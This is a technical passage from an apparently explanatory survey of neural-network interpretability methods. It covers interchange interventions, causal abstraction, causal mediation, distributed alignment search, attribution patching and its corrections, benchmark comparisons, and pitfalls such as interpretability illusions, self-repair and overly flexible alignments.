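Both papers can be right, because they use different standards. Jain and Wallace's experiments are good evidence that an attention weight doesn't measure a token's effect on the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that the weights still aren't arbitrary. In the later layers of a modern transformer, the vector at a token's position also includes information from other tokens, so a high weight on the position of "Paris" may have little to do with the word "Paris".

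### Scores for sparse-autoencoder features

Most of these checks concern pixels or words, but Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied one to internal units in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to describe the layer 7 activations in terms of 32,768 features. They trained a probe to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. For 116 features, they then increased the feature's activation and measured how much this changed the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

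| Scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, MLP probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, MLP probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |

The correlations of about 0.26 to 0.28 are statistically significant but modest. None of the SHAP or integrated-gradients scores correlated significantly with the sign of the effect. The attribution methods did agree with each other fairly well on the MLP probe, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. This is direct evidence that methods can agree with each other and still predict the effect of an intervention poorly.

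The result about signs is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems. The scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences, compared with a background of 100 sentences. For a linear probe, Xie and Al-Moubayed note that such a score equals the feature's weight times the difference between its average activation in the two groups. Both groups come from the same dataset, so that difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. The probe's weights don't depend on this difference, which probably explains why they predicted the sign much better. Shapley values should have the same problem with any probe, because swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of every score.

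Scores for individual sentences did somewhat better. Among features that were active in a sentence, their average correlation with the signed effect of removing the feature was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the MLP probe, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. These correlations are still low, but inaccurate SHAP scores are only one possible reason. SHAP explained the probe, while the intervention acted on the language model, so even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail to predict the intervention's effect if the model didn't use what the probe had found.

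Xie and Al-Moubayed ran another test in which they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only emotional word from another, and checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activation had changed. The AUROC was 0.79 for added clauses and 0.52 for deleted words, where guessing gives 0.5. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. All these results come from one small model, one layer and one task, and smaller samples of 20 features gave results too unstable to pass their statistical checks.

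### Interventions that the model was trained for

The deletion tests and the experiment on GPT-2 both judge scores by an intervention, and so they depend on the intervention being a sensible one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this part of the definition. On their proposal, attribution scores are faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions, and under two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

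|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the observed change in the output, and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the scores alone imply. The second requirement, validity, is that training prepared the model for the altered inputs or activations. A score that correctly predicts the effect of replacing a word with a vector of zeros doesn't meet this requirement if the model never saw such vectors in training.

Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, and the paper promotes the company's own model, Steerling-8B. This model learned to write by filling in masked tokens, so masking a token to measure its importance gives the model the kind of input it was trained on. This does what Hooker and colleagues' retraining was meant to do, with the advantage that the scores and the test concern the same network.

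Validity is the more useful half of the definition. Agreement is easy to achieve when the intervention masks one token, because Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the change in output when the mask replaces it. It is harder to achieve when the intervention masks several tokens at once. Suppose a review calls a film "dull and tedious", and the model's output for "negative" is 3 with both words, 3 with either one, and 0 with neither. Masking one word changes nothing, so each word gets an attribution score of 0. The sum of these scores predicts that masking both words would also change nothing, but the output actually falls by 3.

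Most language models are trained to predict the next token on text that contains no masks, so scores from masking would fail the validity condition for these models. Replacing a word with another real word comes closer to meeting the condition, because the result can still be an ordinary sentence.

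## Testing a hypothesis by swapping activations between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces some of the network's activations on a base input with activations from a run on a real source input. This is similar to replacing a word in the input with another real word. The network does produce the replacement values, although it may never have produced them alongside the base input's other activations.

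Researchers turned to such swaps because probes can't measure a unit's effect on the output, and attribution scores measure the size of that effect but don't show what role the unit plays. In the adding network that uses the partial sum, for example, units 1 and 3 both score 3 on the input (1, 2, 3), although unit 1 holds the sum of the first two numbers and unit 3 copies the third.

### From a hypothesis to a prediction

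Geiger and colleagues call their procedure causal abstraction analysis. It has five steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. For the adder, the model computes s = x + y and then outputs s + z.
2. Align each intermediate variable with a place in the network, such as the activation vector at one layer and one token.
3. Choose a base input and a source input. In the causal model, set the variable to its value on the source and work out the output. This is the prediction.
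4. Swap the activations at the aligned place, run the rest of the network, and record its output.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the output matches the prediction.

If the outputs match for every pair, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that every change to the variable has the same effect as the corresponding change to the activations. The adder has 1,000 possible inputs, which form a million ordered pairs, so a computer can check them all. Language has too many possible inputs for this, so researchers test a sample of pairs.

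### Does BERT compare noun phrases?

Geiger and colleagues applied the procedure to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A program generated the sentences from a template. The subject and object each had slots for a quantifier, adjective and noun, and between them were slots for negation, an adverb and a verb. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm labeled each pair by comparing corresponding words, then combining the results into relations between corresponding phrases, and so on up to the whole sentences.

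The experiment used the hardest version of the dataset, where the training examples contain just enough information for a simple symbolic program to solve the test. BERT got 88.5% of the test right and a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads text in both directions) got 46.3%, although both had learned more than 99% of the training examples. Without pretraining on ordinary text, BERT got about 49%.

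Geiger and colleagues tested, one phrase at a time, whether BERT succeeded by comparing phrases, as the labelling algorithm does. The causal model for the object noun phrase computes the relation between the two object noun phrases, then combines that relation with the other words to get the answer. The following example uses sentences of the same form.

| | First sentence | Second sentence | First object phrase is | Answer |
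|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | some baker sells some old book | some baker sells some book | narrower | entailment |
| Source | every baker admits no idea | every baker admits no odd idea | broader | entailment |
| Base with the source's relation | | | broader | neutral |

The causal model predicts "neutral" after the swap, because some baker selling some book doesn't imply that some baker sells an old one. The answer to both original inputs is "entailment", so a network unaffected by the swap would fail this test, as would one that copied the source's answer.

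For each phrase, the researchers tried dozens of places in BERT, across 11 layers. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and, at each place, swapped activations for all million ordered pairs. They didn't expect a perfect match, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted output. At least one swap in the set also had to change the predicted answer. Otherwise, a place with no effect on the output could pass on swaps that were predicted to change nothing.

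| Phrase or word | LSTM (% of examples) | BERT (% of examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | 0.7 | 38.3 |
| Negation | 0.7 | 21.4 |
| Object adjective | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| Subject quantifier | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| Verb phrase | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Subject noun phrase | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Subject noun | 1.2 | 5.5 |

The best place for the object noun phrase was at layer 4, on the token of the first sentence's object adjective. Variants of this causal model that added one word to the phrase or left out one or two all did worse, with sets between 8.8% and 37.2%. The best variant, which added the first sentence's subject noun, was so close to 38.3% that the difference deserves little weight.

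### Probes and gradients on the same network

Geiger and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the relation between the object noun phrases. The probes could predict it from activations at nearly every place tested, but swapping activations worked well at only a few. Much of the information the probes detected therefore either went unused or had no effect when changed at one place alone.

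Selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on a control task, couldn't show which places BERT uses. The control task gave each combination of words a random relation. Noun phrases have so many combinations that the probes couldn't memorise them, so control accuracy was close to chance everywhere and selectivity was just accuracy minus a constant. There are so few pairs of quantifiers that the probes memorised them all, which left selectivity near zero.

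The comparison with integrated gradients used pairs of sentences that differed at only one position, such as "sleepy" in one and "hungry" in the other. At BERT's first layer, the tokens at that position had positive scores on average, clearly different from those at a randomly chosen position where the sentences matched. This makes sense, because the answer would change if the two adjectives were the same. The scores add causal evidence that BERT's answer depends on those tokens, but they don't show whether BERT compares them or what it does with the result. At later layers, most of the attribution went to the token from which the classifier takes its answer, which shows even less about the steps in between.

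### What a 38% match establishes

The 38.3% figure is the share of examples in the largest consistent set, not the share of swaps that succeeded. The measure is very strict because one failed swap between two examples keeps them out of the same set. If 1% of all swaps failed at random, the largest consistent set would contain only about 200 of the 1,000 examples. The share of swaps that matched the causal model could therefore be much higher than 38%. But some of those matches are weak evidence, because the causal model often predicts that a swap will change nothing.

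For the 383 examples in the set, changing the activation at this one place has exactly the effect that changing the relation has in the causal model. For the other 617, BERT may use different steps or store the relation somewhere else. The researchers found the set by looking for swaps that worked, so they can't predict whether a new example will belong to it. They also tested each phrase separately, so the results don't show whether BERT carries out the whole algorithm.

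The result may not apply to models trained on other data, because BERT's training data included matching phrases labelled with their relations. Without these phrases, its test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The labels trained BERT directly on the relations, which training only on whole sentences would not do. The LSTM had the same training but showed almost no sign of the relations, so labelled phrases alone don't produce this structure.

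### Measuring how much of an effect passes through one part

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the effect of a change in the input passes through a chosen part of the network. Unlike causal abstraction analysis, it does not require a guess about what an activation represents. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with an example from medicine. A drug may affect a patient's illness directly, but it may also cause headaches that the patient treats with aspirin, which has its own effect on the illness. Similarly, a neuron can carry part of the effect that a change in the input has on the network's output.

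They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional increase in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Two further measurements separate the effect that passes through a neuron from the rest:

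- For the indirect effect, keep "nurse" in the text but give the neuron its activation from the "man" sentence.
- For the direct effect, change the text to "man" but hold the neuron at its activation from the "nurse" sentence.

The indirect effect is the result of an interchange intervention with "nurse" as the base and "man" as the source.

Vig and colleagues also swapped attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each have their own attention weights. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Swapping 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads had as large an effect as swapping all of them. The other 134 heads also had effects, but many heads reduced the total, offsetting others that increased it. For example, if three heads had separate effects of 3, 2 and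 −2, the total would be 3, the same as the effect of the first head alone.

Mediation analysis is useful for finding the parts of a network through which a change in the input affects the output. Unlike a causal model, it doesn't predict a particular output for each swap, so a large indirect effect is compatible with many accounts of what a part computes.

### Learning which direction to swap

Both studies swapped whole neurons, heads or activation vectors, but a variable may lie along a direction that mixes many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a small network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are true. With inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, it computes

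h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. The answer is right for all four inputs. We might guess that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. To test this, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping in the first input should make both inputs true. But replacing h₁ with its source value of 0.60 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still answers "false".

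The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden vector back recovers x₁ and x₂. If the researcher then swaps x₁ between inputs and reapplies the rotation, h becomes (0.60, 1.28) and the network answers "true", as predicted. The earlier swap failed because it was along the wrong direction, not because the hypothesis about the steps was wrong.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. To swap along one direction w of length 1, the researcher replaces only the activation's component along it:

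h′ = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base) w

A variable can also occupy several perpendicular directions. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the directions so that the network's output after each swap matches the causal model's prediction. Its score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. A probe, by contrast, learns to predict a label from the activations. Emneby and colleagues used DAS to find the direction they compared with their birth-year probes.

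The 2023 study first tested a network that takes two pairs of objects and returns true if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The causal model checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS reached 100% accuracy, while the best alignment found by searching through groups of neurons reached 60%. Chance is 50%. The researchers then searched the directions that represent the first pair's equality for a part that stored the first object's identity. Accuracy was only about 51%, which suggests that the network stores whether the objects are equal rather than which objects they are.

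They got a different result for BERT on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS reached 100% accuracy for a causal model with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. But they could split the directions for the entailment variable into parts that stored the identity of each word, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT apparently stored the two words together there and worked out their relation later.

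So a perfect score for a variable may not show whether the network has already computed it. The same doubt applies to the object noun phrases in the 2021 study. The swaps would have the same results if the activation at layer 4 only stored the nouns and adjectives, and later layers compared them.

The reported accuracies may be somewhat too high, because they come from the swaps used for training and the tables give the best of three runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a stricter practice, scoring the learned directions on new swaps. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that answered at chance. DAS couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search. A high score is therefore more convincing if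 the same search fails on a random network of the same size. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the approach to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

### Estimating swaps with a gradient

Each swap requires running at least part of the network again. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Swapping each one separately would take billions of runs. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every swap at once:

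estimated effect = (a_source − a_base) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the activation, M is the output measure, and the gradient comes from the base run. Each pair of prompts requires two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units are scored. In the adder that uses units 1 and 3, the estimated effect of swapping unit 1's activation from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) is (9 − 3) × 1 = 6, and the output does rise by 6. The estimate is exact because the output depends linearly on the unit.

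The gradient estimate can be badly wrong when the relationship is not linear. In the saturation example, where the output levels off above x = 1, the estimated effect of replacing x = 2 with 0 is zero, but the true effect is −1. This often happens in attention. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change to its activations hardly affects the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a full swap may move the weight to another token. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly after each swap and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the relevant activations takes less computation than two more forward runs.

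Kramár and colleagues also found errors caused by cancellation. An activation can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, so a 10% error in one part makes the total ten times too small. To reduce this problem, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, take the absolute value of each resulting estimate, and average these values. This requires one backward pass per layer.

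Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank all the units by estimated effect, then run real swaps on the highest-ranked ones. These swaps reveal units whose effects the gradient overestimated, but they miss important units whose estimates were near zero. The researchers therefore also swap random groups of the remaining units, which puts a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

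### Improving the estimate

Integrated gradients suggests another correction. Instead of using the gradient from the base run alone, a researcher can average it over a path between the two inputs:

estimated effect = (a_source − a_base) · (1/T) Σ ∂M/∂a, evaluated at T points on the path

In the saturation example, the average gradient along the path is 0.5, so the estimate is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) credits Hanna and colleagues (2024) with using this average in attribution patching. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradient at the middle of each step, which makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/T² rather than 1/T, without extra computation.

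The common version moves the whole input gradually from base to source, so all the activations change together. A swap changes one activation and keeps the base input, so this average remains an approximation even with many points. Moving the activations themselves comes closer to the actual swap but multiplies the computation by the number of layers. *RelP* (2025) keeps the computation close to that of ordinary attribution patching by replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method.

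Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for how fast the gradient changes. With δ as the difference between the source and base activations, and H as the matrix of second derivatives of M, their estimate is

δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

For M = a², changing a from 1 to 2 raises the output by 3. The gradient alone gives 2, and the second term adds the missing 1. A high ratio of the second term to the first, which is 0.5 here, also warns that an estimate may be inaccurate. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

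The correction was tested on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2, attribution patching's average error for the five most important attention heads was 18% of the range of true effects. The correction reduced this to 12%, and splitting the change into five steps, with a correction at each, reduced it to 3%. Path averaging with ten points did about as well. One head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction raised it to 12th.

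The method works much worse in some other cases. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for the formula. Using five steps instead lowered the error to 18%. On factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, even the five-step version only reduced the error from 53% to 49%. A single correction also can't help with the saturation example, where both the first and second derivatives are zero at x = 2.

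Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the response of the whole later network, and found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function hardly predicted the error. Kramár and colleagues emphasize the attention step immediately after an activation. Both explanations can be correct, because Zhang and Wang drew their conclusion from neurons in MLP layers, while Kramár and colleagues found the problem in the activations that determine attention weights.

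### Results on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same models and tasks. One part tests whether a method can find a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that is responsible for a behaviour. The researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its activations from a source input, and calculate

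faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m measures the model's preference between the base and source answers, and "empty" means that they have replaced everything. A value of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the full model's. The scores below are the average distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. "Names" is the task about Mary and John. The last two rows come from a 2025 competition on the same benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

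| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real swaps | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Path average over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Path average over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | not run |
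| Selection by consistent sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | not run |

Path averaging over inputs did best overall in the original comparison. It helped greatly with names in Qwen-2.5, but ordinary attribution patching did better on the harder science questions. Surprisingly, real swaps did much worse than their faster approximations in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because real swaps take so long. They also note that a method which tests each connection separately may not predict the effect of replacing many at once. That limitation also applies to the approximations, so it can't by itself explain why real swaps did worse.

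The competition entries made small gains. One averaged the scores from three forms of attribution patching and a method that learns which connections to remove. Another kept only connections whose estimated effect had a consistent sign across resampled data. This entry had the lowest or joint lowest score on the names task in both models, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won.

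The benchmark's other part tests whether a method can find a particular variable. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 by the school method carries a 1, while adding 30 and 47 involves no carry. Swapping only the carry from the second sum into the first should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32. With DAS, 65% of swaps produced the predicted answer at the best layer of Llama-3.1, but only 35% did at the best layer of Gemma-2. Gemma-2 may add in some other way, or DAS may not have found the right directions.

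The test on multiple-choice questions separates the position of the right answer from its label, two variables that ordinary behaviour can't distinguish. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, labelled D, in the base question and the second option, labelled X, in the source question. Swapping in the source answer's position should make the model choose B, the second label in the base question, while swapping in its label should make the model choose X. In Gemma-2, DAS got the predicted result in 93% of swaps for position and 97% for the label, each at its best layer. For position, selecting individual coordinates of the activation vector reached 84%, and selecting sparse-autoencoder features only 65%. On average across the tasks, sparse-autoencoder features were no better than the original coordinates.

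One team in the competition improved on DAS by adding nonlinear steps to its training. The change raised the best layer's accuracy from 64% to 79% when they swapped the country of a city in Llama-3.1, so that a question about Paris should get the answer for another city. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear search might create the variable instead of finding it, as a powerful probe can, and call for more controls. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that DAS treats a successful alignment as enough evidence that the network follows the proposed steps.

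## How causal tests can mislead

A swap can produce exactly the output a hypothesis predicts even when the network normally computes its answer another way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how, using a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds x but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

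| Swapped from x = 5 into x = 1 | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the last row, the researcher scales (1, 1, 0) to length 1, which gives about (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two runs differ by 2.83 along this direction, so the swap adds 2 to each of the first two units. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced the input, but the third unit still holds 1.

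Neither the first nor the second unit would pass the test alone, but together they pass because the first differs between the two inputs and the second can affect the output. The hidden values (3, 2, 1) never occur in an ordinary run. But distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for any direction that gives the right output, so it does not favor the third unit.

### Unused pathways in GPT-2

The MLP layers of a transformer can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer expands its input to 3,072 activations and then projects them down to 768 numbers, which discards changes along at least 2,304 dimensions.

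Makelov and colleagues looked for a misleading direction in the task about Mary and John, where the model should name the person who appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 contributed little. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction for the signal inside that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed.

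| What they swapped | Fall in preference (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same, without the part lost in the projection | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same, without the part the later heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot reach the output eliminated most of the direction's effect. Swapping the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, with a swap along the direction changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

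The residual-stream direction did much better. Its cosine similarity to the direction that the later heads' attention was most sensitive to was also high, at 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token must pass through it. To check a direction found elsewhere, a researcher can swap the whole component, then repeat the original swap without the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers.

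### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this second check can reject a unit that the network does use to compute its output. The copying network's output depends only on the activations' component along (0, 2, 1). The third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part of it perpendicular to (0, 2, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this remaining direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

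The result depends on the length of the remainder, which Wu and colleagues leave at about 0.45. If it is rescaled to 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the swap gives 5 and the third unit passes, contrary to Wu and colleagues' argument that rescaling would only strengthen their objection. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes, because its remainder points along (0, 2, 1) too, and a full swap along that line always transfers the whole output. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the third unit's result. The check is therefore useless in this small network with or without rescaling. It is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, whose output has 768 dimensions.

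Wu and colleagues' broader point doesn't depend on this calculation. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a useful direction may include some of that variation. They think the directions that Makelov and colleagues call illusions reflect how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, where rotating the hidden layer would turn (1, 1, 0) into an ordinary working unit.

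The two teams disagree less about GPT-2. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, DAS produced the predicted answer in about 70% of swaps in the residual stream after layer 8 but only 4% in the MLP. They conclude that DAS found no relevant structure in the MLP. They also warn that a large percentage fall in preference can mean very little. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has fallen by half but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often share a signal, so a part that shifts the preference by half can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own. This is a good reason to report both the change in preference and how often swaps produce the predicted answer, but neither measure shows that the MLP normally carries the signal.

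### Other parts can compensate

Removing a component can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an important part look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways:

- The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. They calculated it by applying the model's final step, which turns vectors into word scores, to the layer's output alone.
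- The total effect is the change in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond. They used 15 replacement prompts, since the results varied a good deal from one to another.

The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, even though removing a layer's output could also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before, and some later MLP layers lowered the word's score less.

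Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the word's score, a later attention layer adds 1, and a later MLP subtracts 2. If we disable the first layer, the later attention layer adds 3 and the MLP subtracts only 1. These changes offset 3 of the 4 points lost, so the score falls by only 1.

The total effect of 1 correctly describes what happens without the layer, but it is not the layer's contribution when the network is intact.

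McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace any that were cut off. They note that the compensation is only partial. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which would have given it practice at coping with missing units. Earlier work on the names task had found backup heads that behave somewhat like the main ones. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also examine self-repair.

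To detect compensation, a researcher can measure the direct effect of every later layer before and after removing a layer. A later layer whose effect grows may be a backup, and disabling both layers together tests whether it was hiding the first layer's effect. Measuring direct effects alone is not enough, because an early layer may affect the output mainly by supplying information to later layers.

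### A flexible alignment can do the computation

Swaps along learned directions depend on how the researcher translates between the network's activations and the variables of the proposed algorithm. If the translation is flexible enough, it can carry out the algorithm itself.

The first adding network from the start shows how little flexibility this can take. Its hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and its output copies the middle one, so it never uses the partial sum in unit 1. Suppose a researcher rewrites the activations as three new coordinates:

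- a = unit 1
- b = unit 3
- c = unit 2 − unit 1 − unit 3

The researcher can always recover the original activations, because unit 2 = a + b + c. On the input (1, 2, 3), a, b and c are 3, 3 and 0. Swapping in a = 9 from (4, 5, 6) and translating back gives unit 2 a value of 9 + 3 + 0 = 12, as the false hypothesis predicts. The result matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, but the addition happens in the translation rather than in the network. DAS cannot make this particular mistake because it allows only rotations, and no rotation of these three units makes every such swap succeed.

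In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove a much more general result. If the translation at each layer can be any reversible function, then any algorithm that solves the task can pass a perfect interchange test on any network that solves it. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
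- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

These conditions let a translation work like a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so the translation can map them to the values that the algorithm's variables should have for that input. After a swap, it can map the new combination of values to activations that produce the required output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. This works almost regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

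Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible translations to see whether this could happen in practice. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the translations made a network with random weights give the predicted answer more than 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On the names task, they tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one variable, for whether the repeated name came first or second. Nonlinear translations reached nearly 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, even though those models could not do the task.

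A flexible translation can learn the algorithm just as a powerful probe can learn the labels, and some of the remedies are similar. Researchers can run the search on random networks, or adapt Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, as Arora and colleagues did in 2024. They can also test the translation on examples unlike its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on different names, accuracy on the names task was low, so the translation had not learned a general rule.

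Another remedy is to allow only linear translations. For the 410-million-parameter model, these came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. This supports the restriction, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify it formally. Linear translations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that they too may learn part of it. The restriction would also miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma, and advise researchers to use linear translations when they have reason to expect that the network encodes the variable linearly.

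An alignment result is still good evidence if its translation is simple, works on a trained network, fails on random ones and succeeds on new kinds of examples. The theorem proves only that a perfect translation exists. Training may not find it, and it may not work on new examples. Even the nonlinear translations stayed at about 50% for the hypothesis that the object-comparing network copies its first object.

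### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even without a flexible translation, a network can satisfy many hypotheses at once. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such hypotheses in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of the many ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is true, check whether only the second is true, and return true if either check succeeds.

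They first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and keeping whatever still computed XOR perfectly, and found 85. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to interpret its units as logical operations that matched their activations. The average was 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where swaps had exactly the predicted effects. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect match for one was not evidence against the other.

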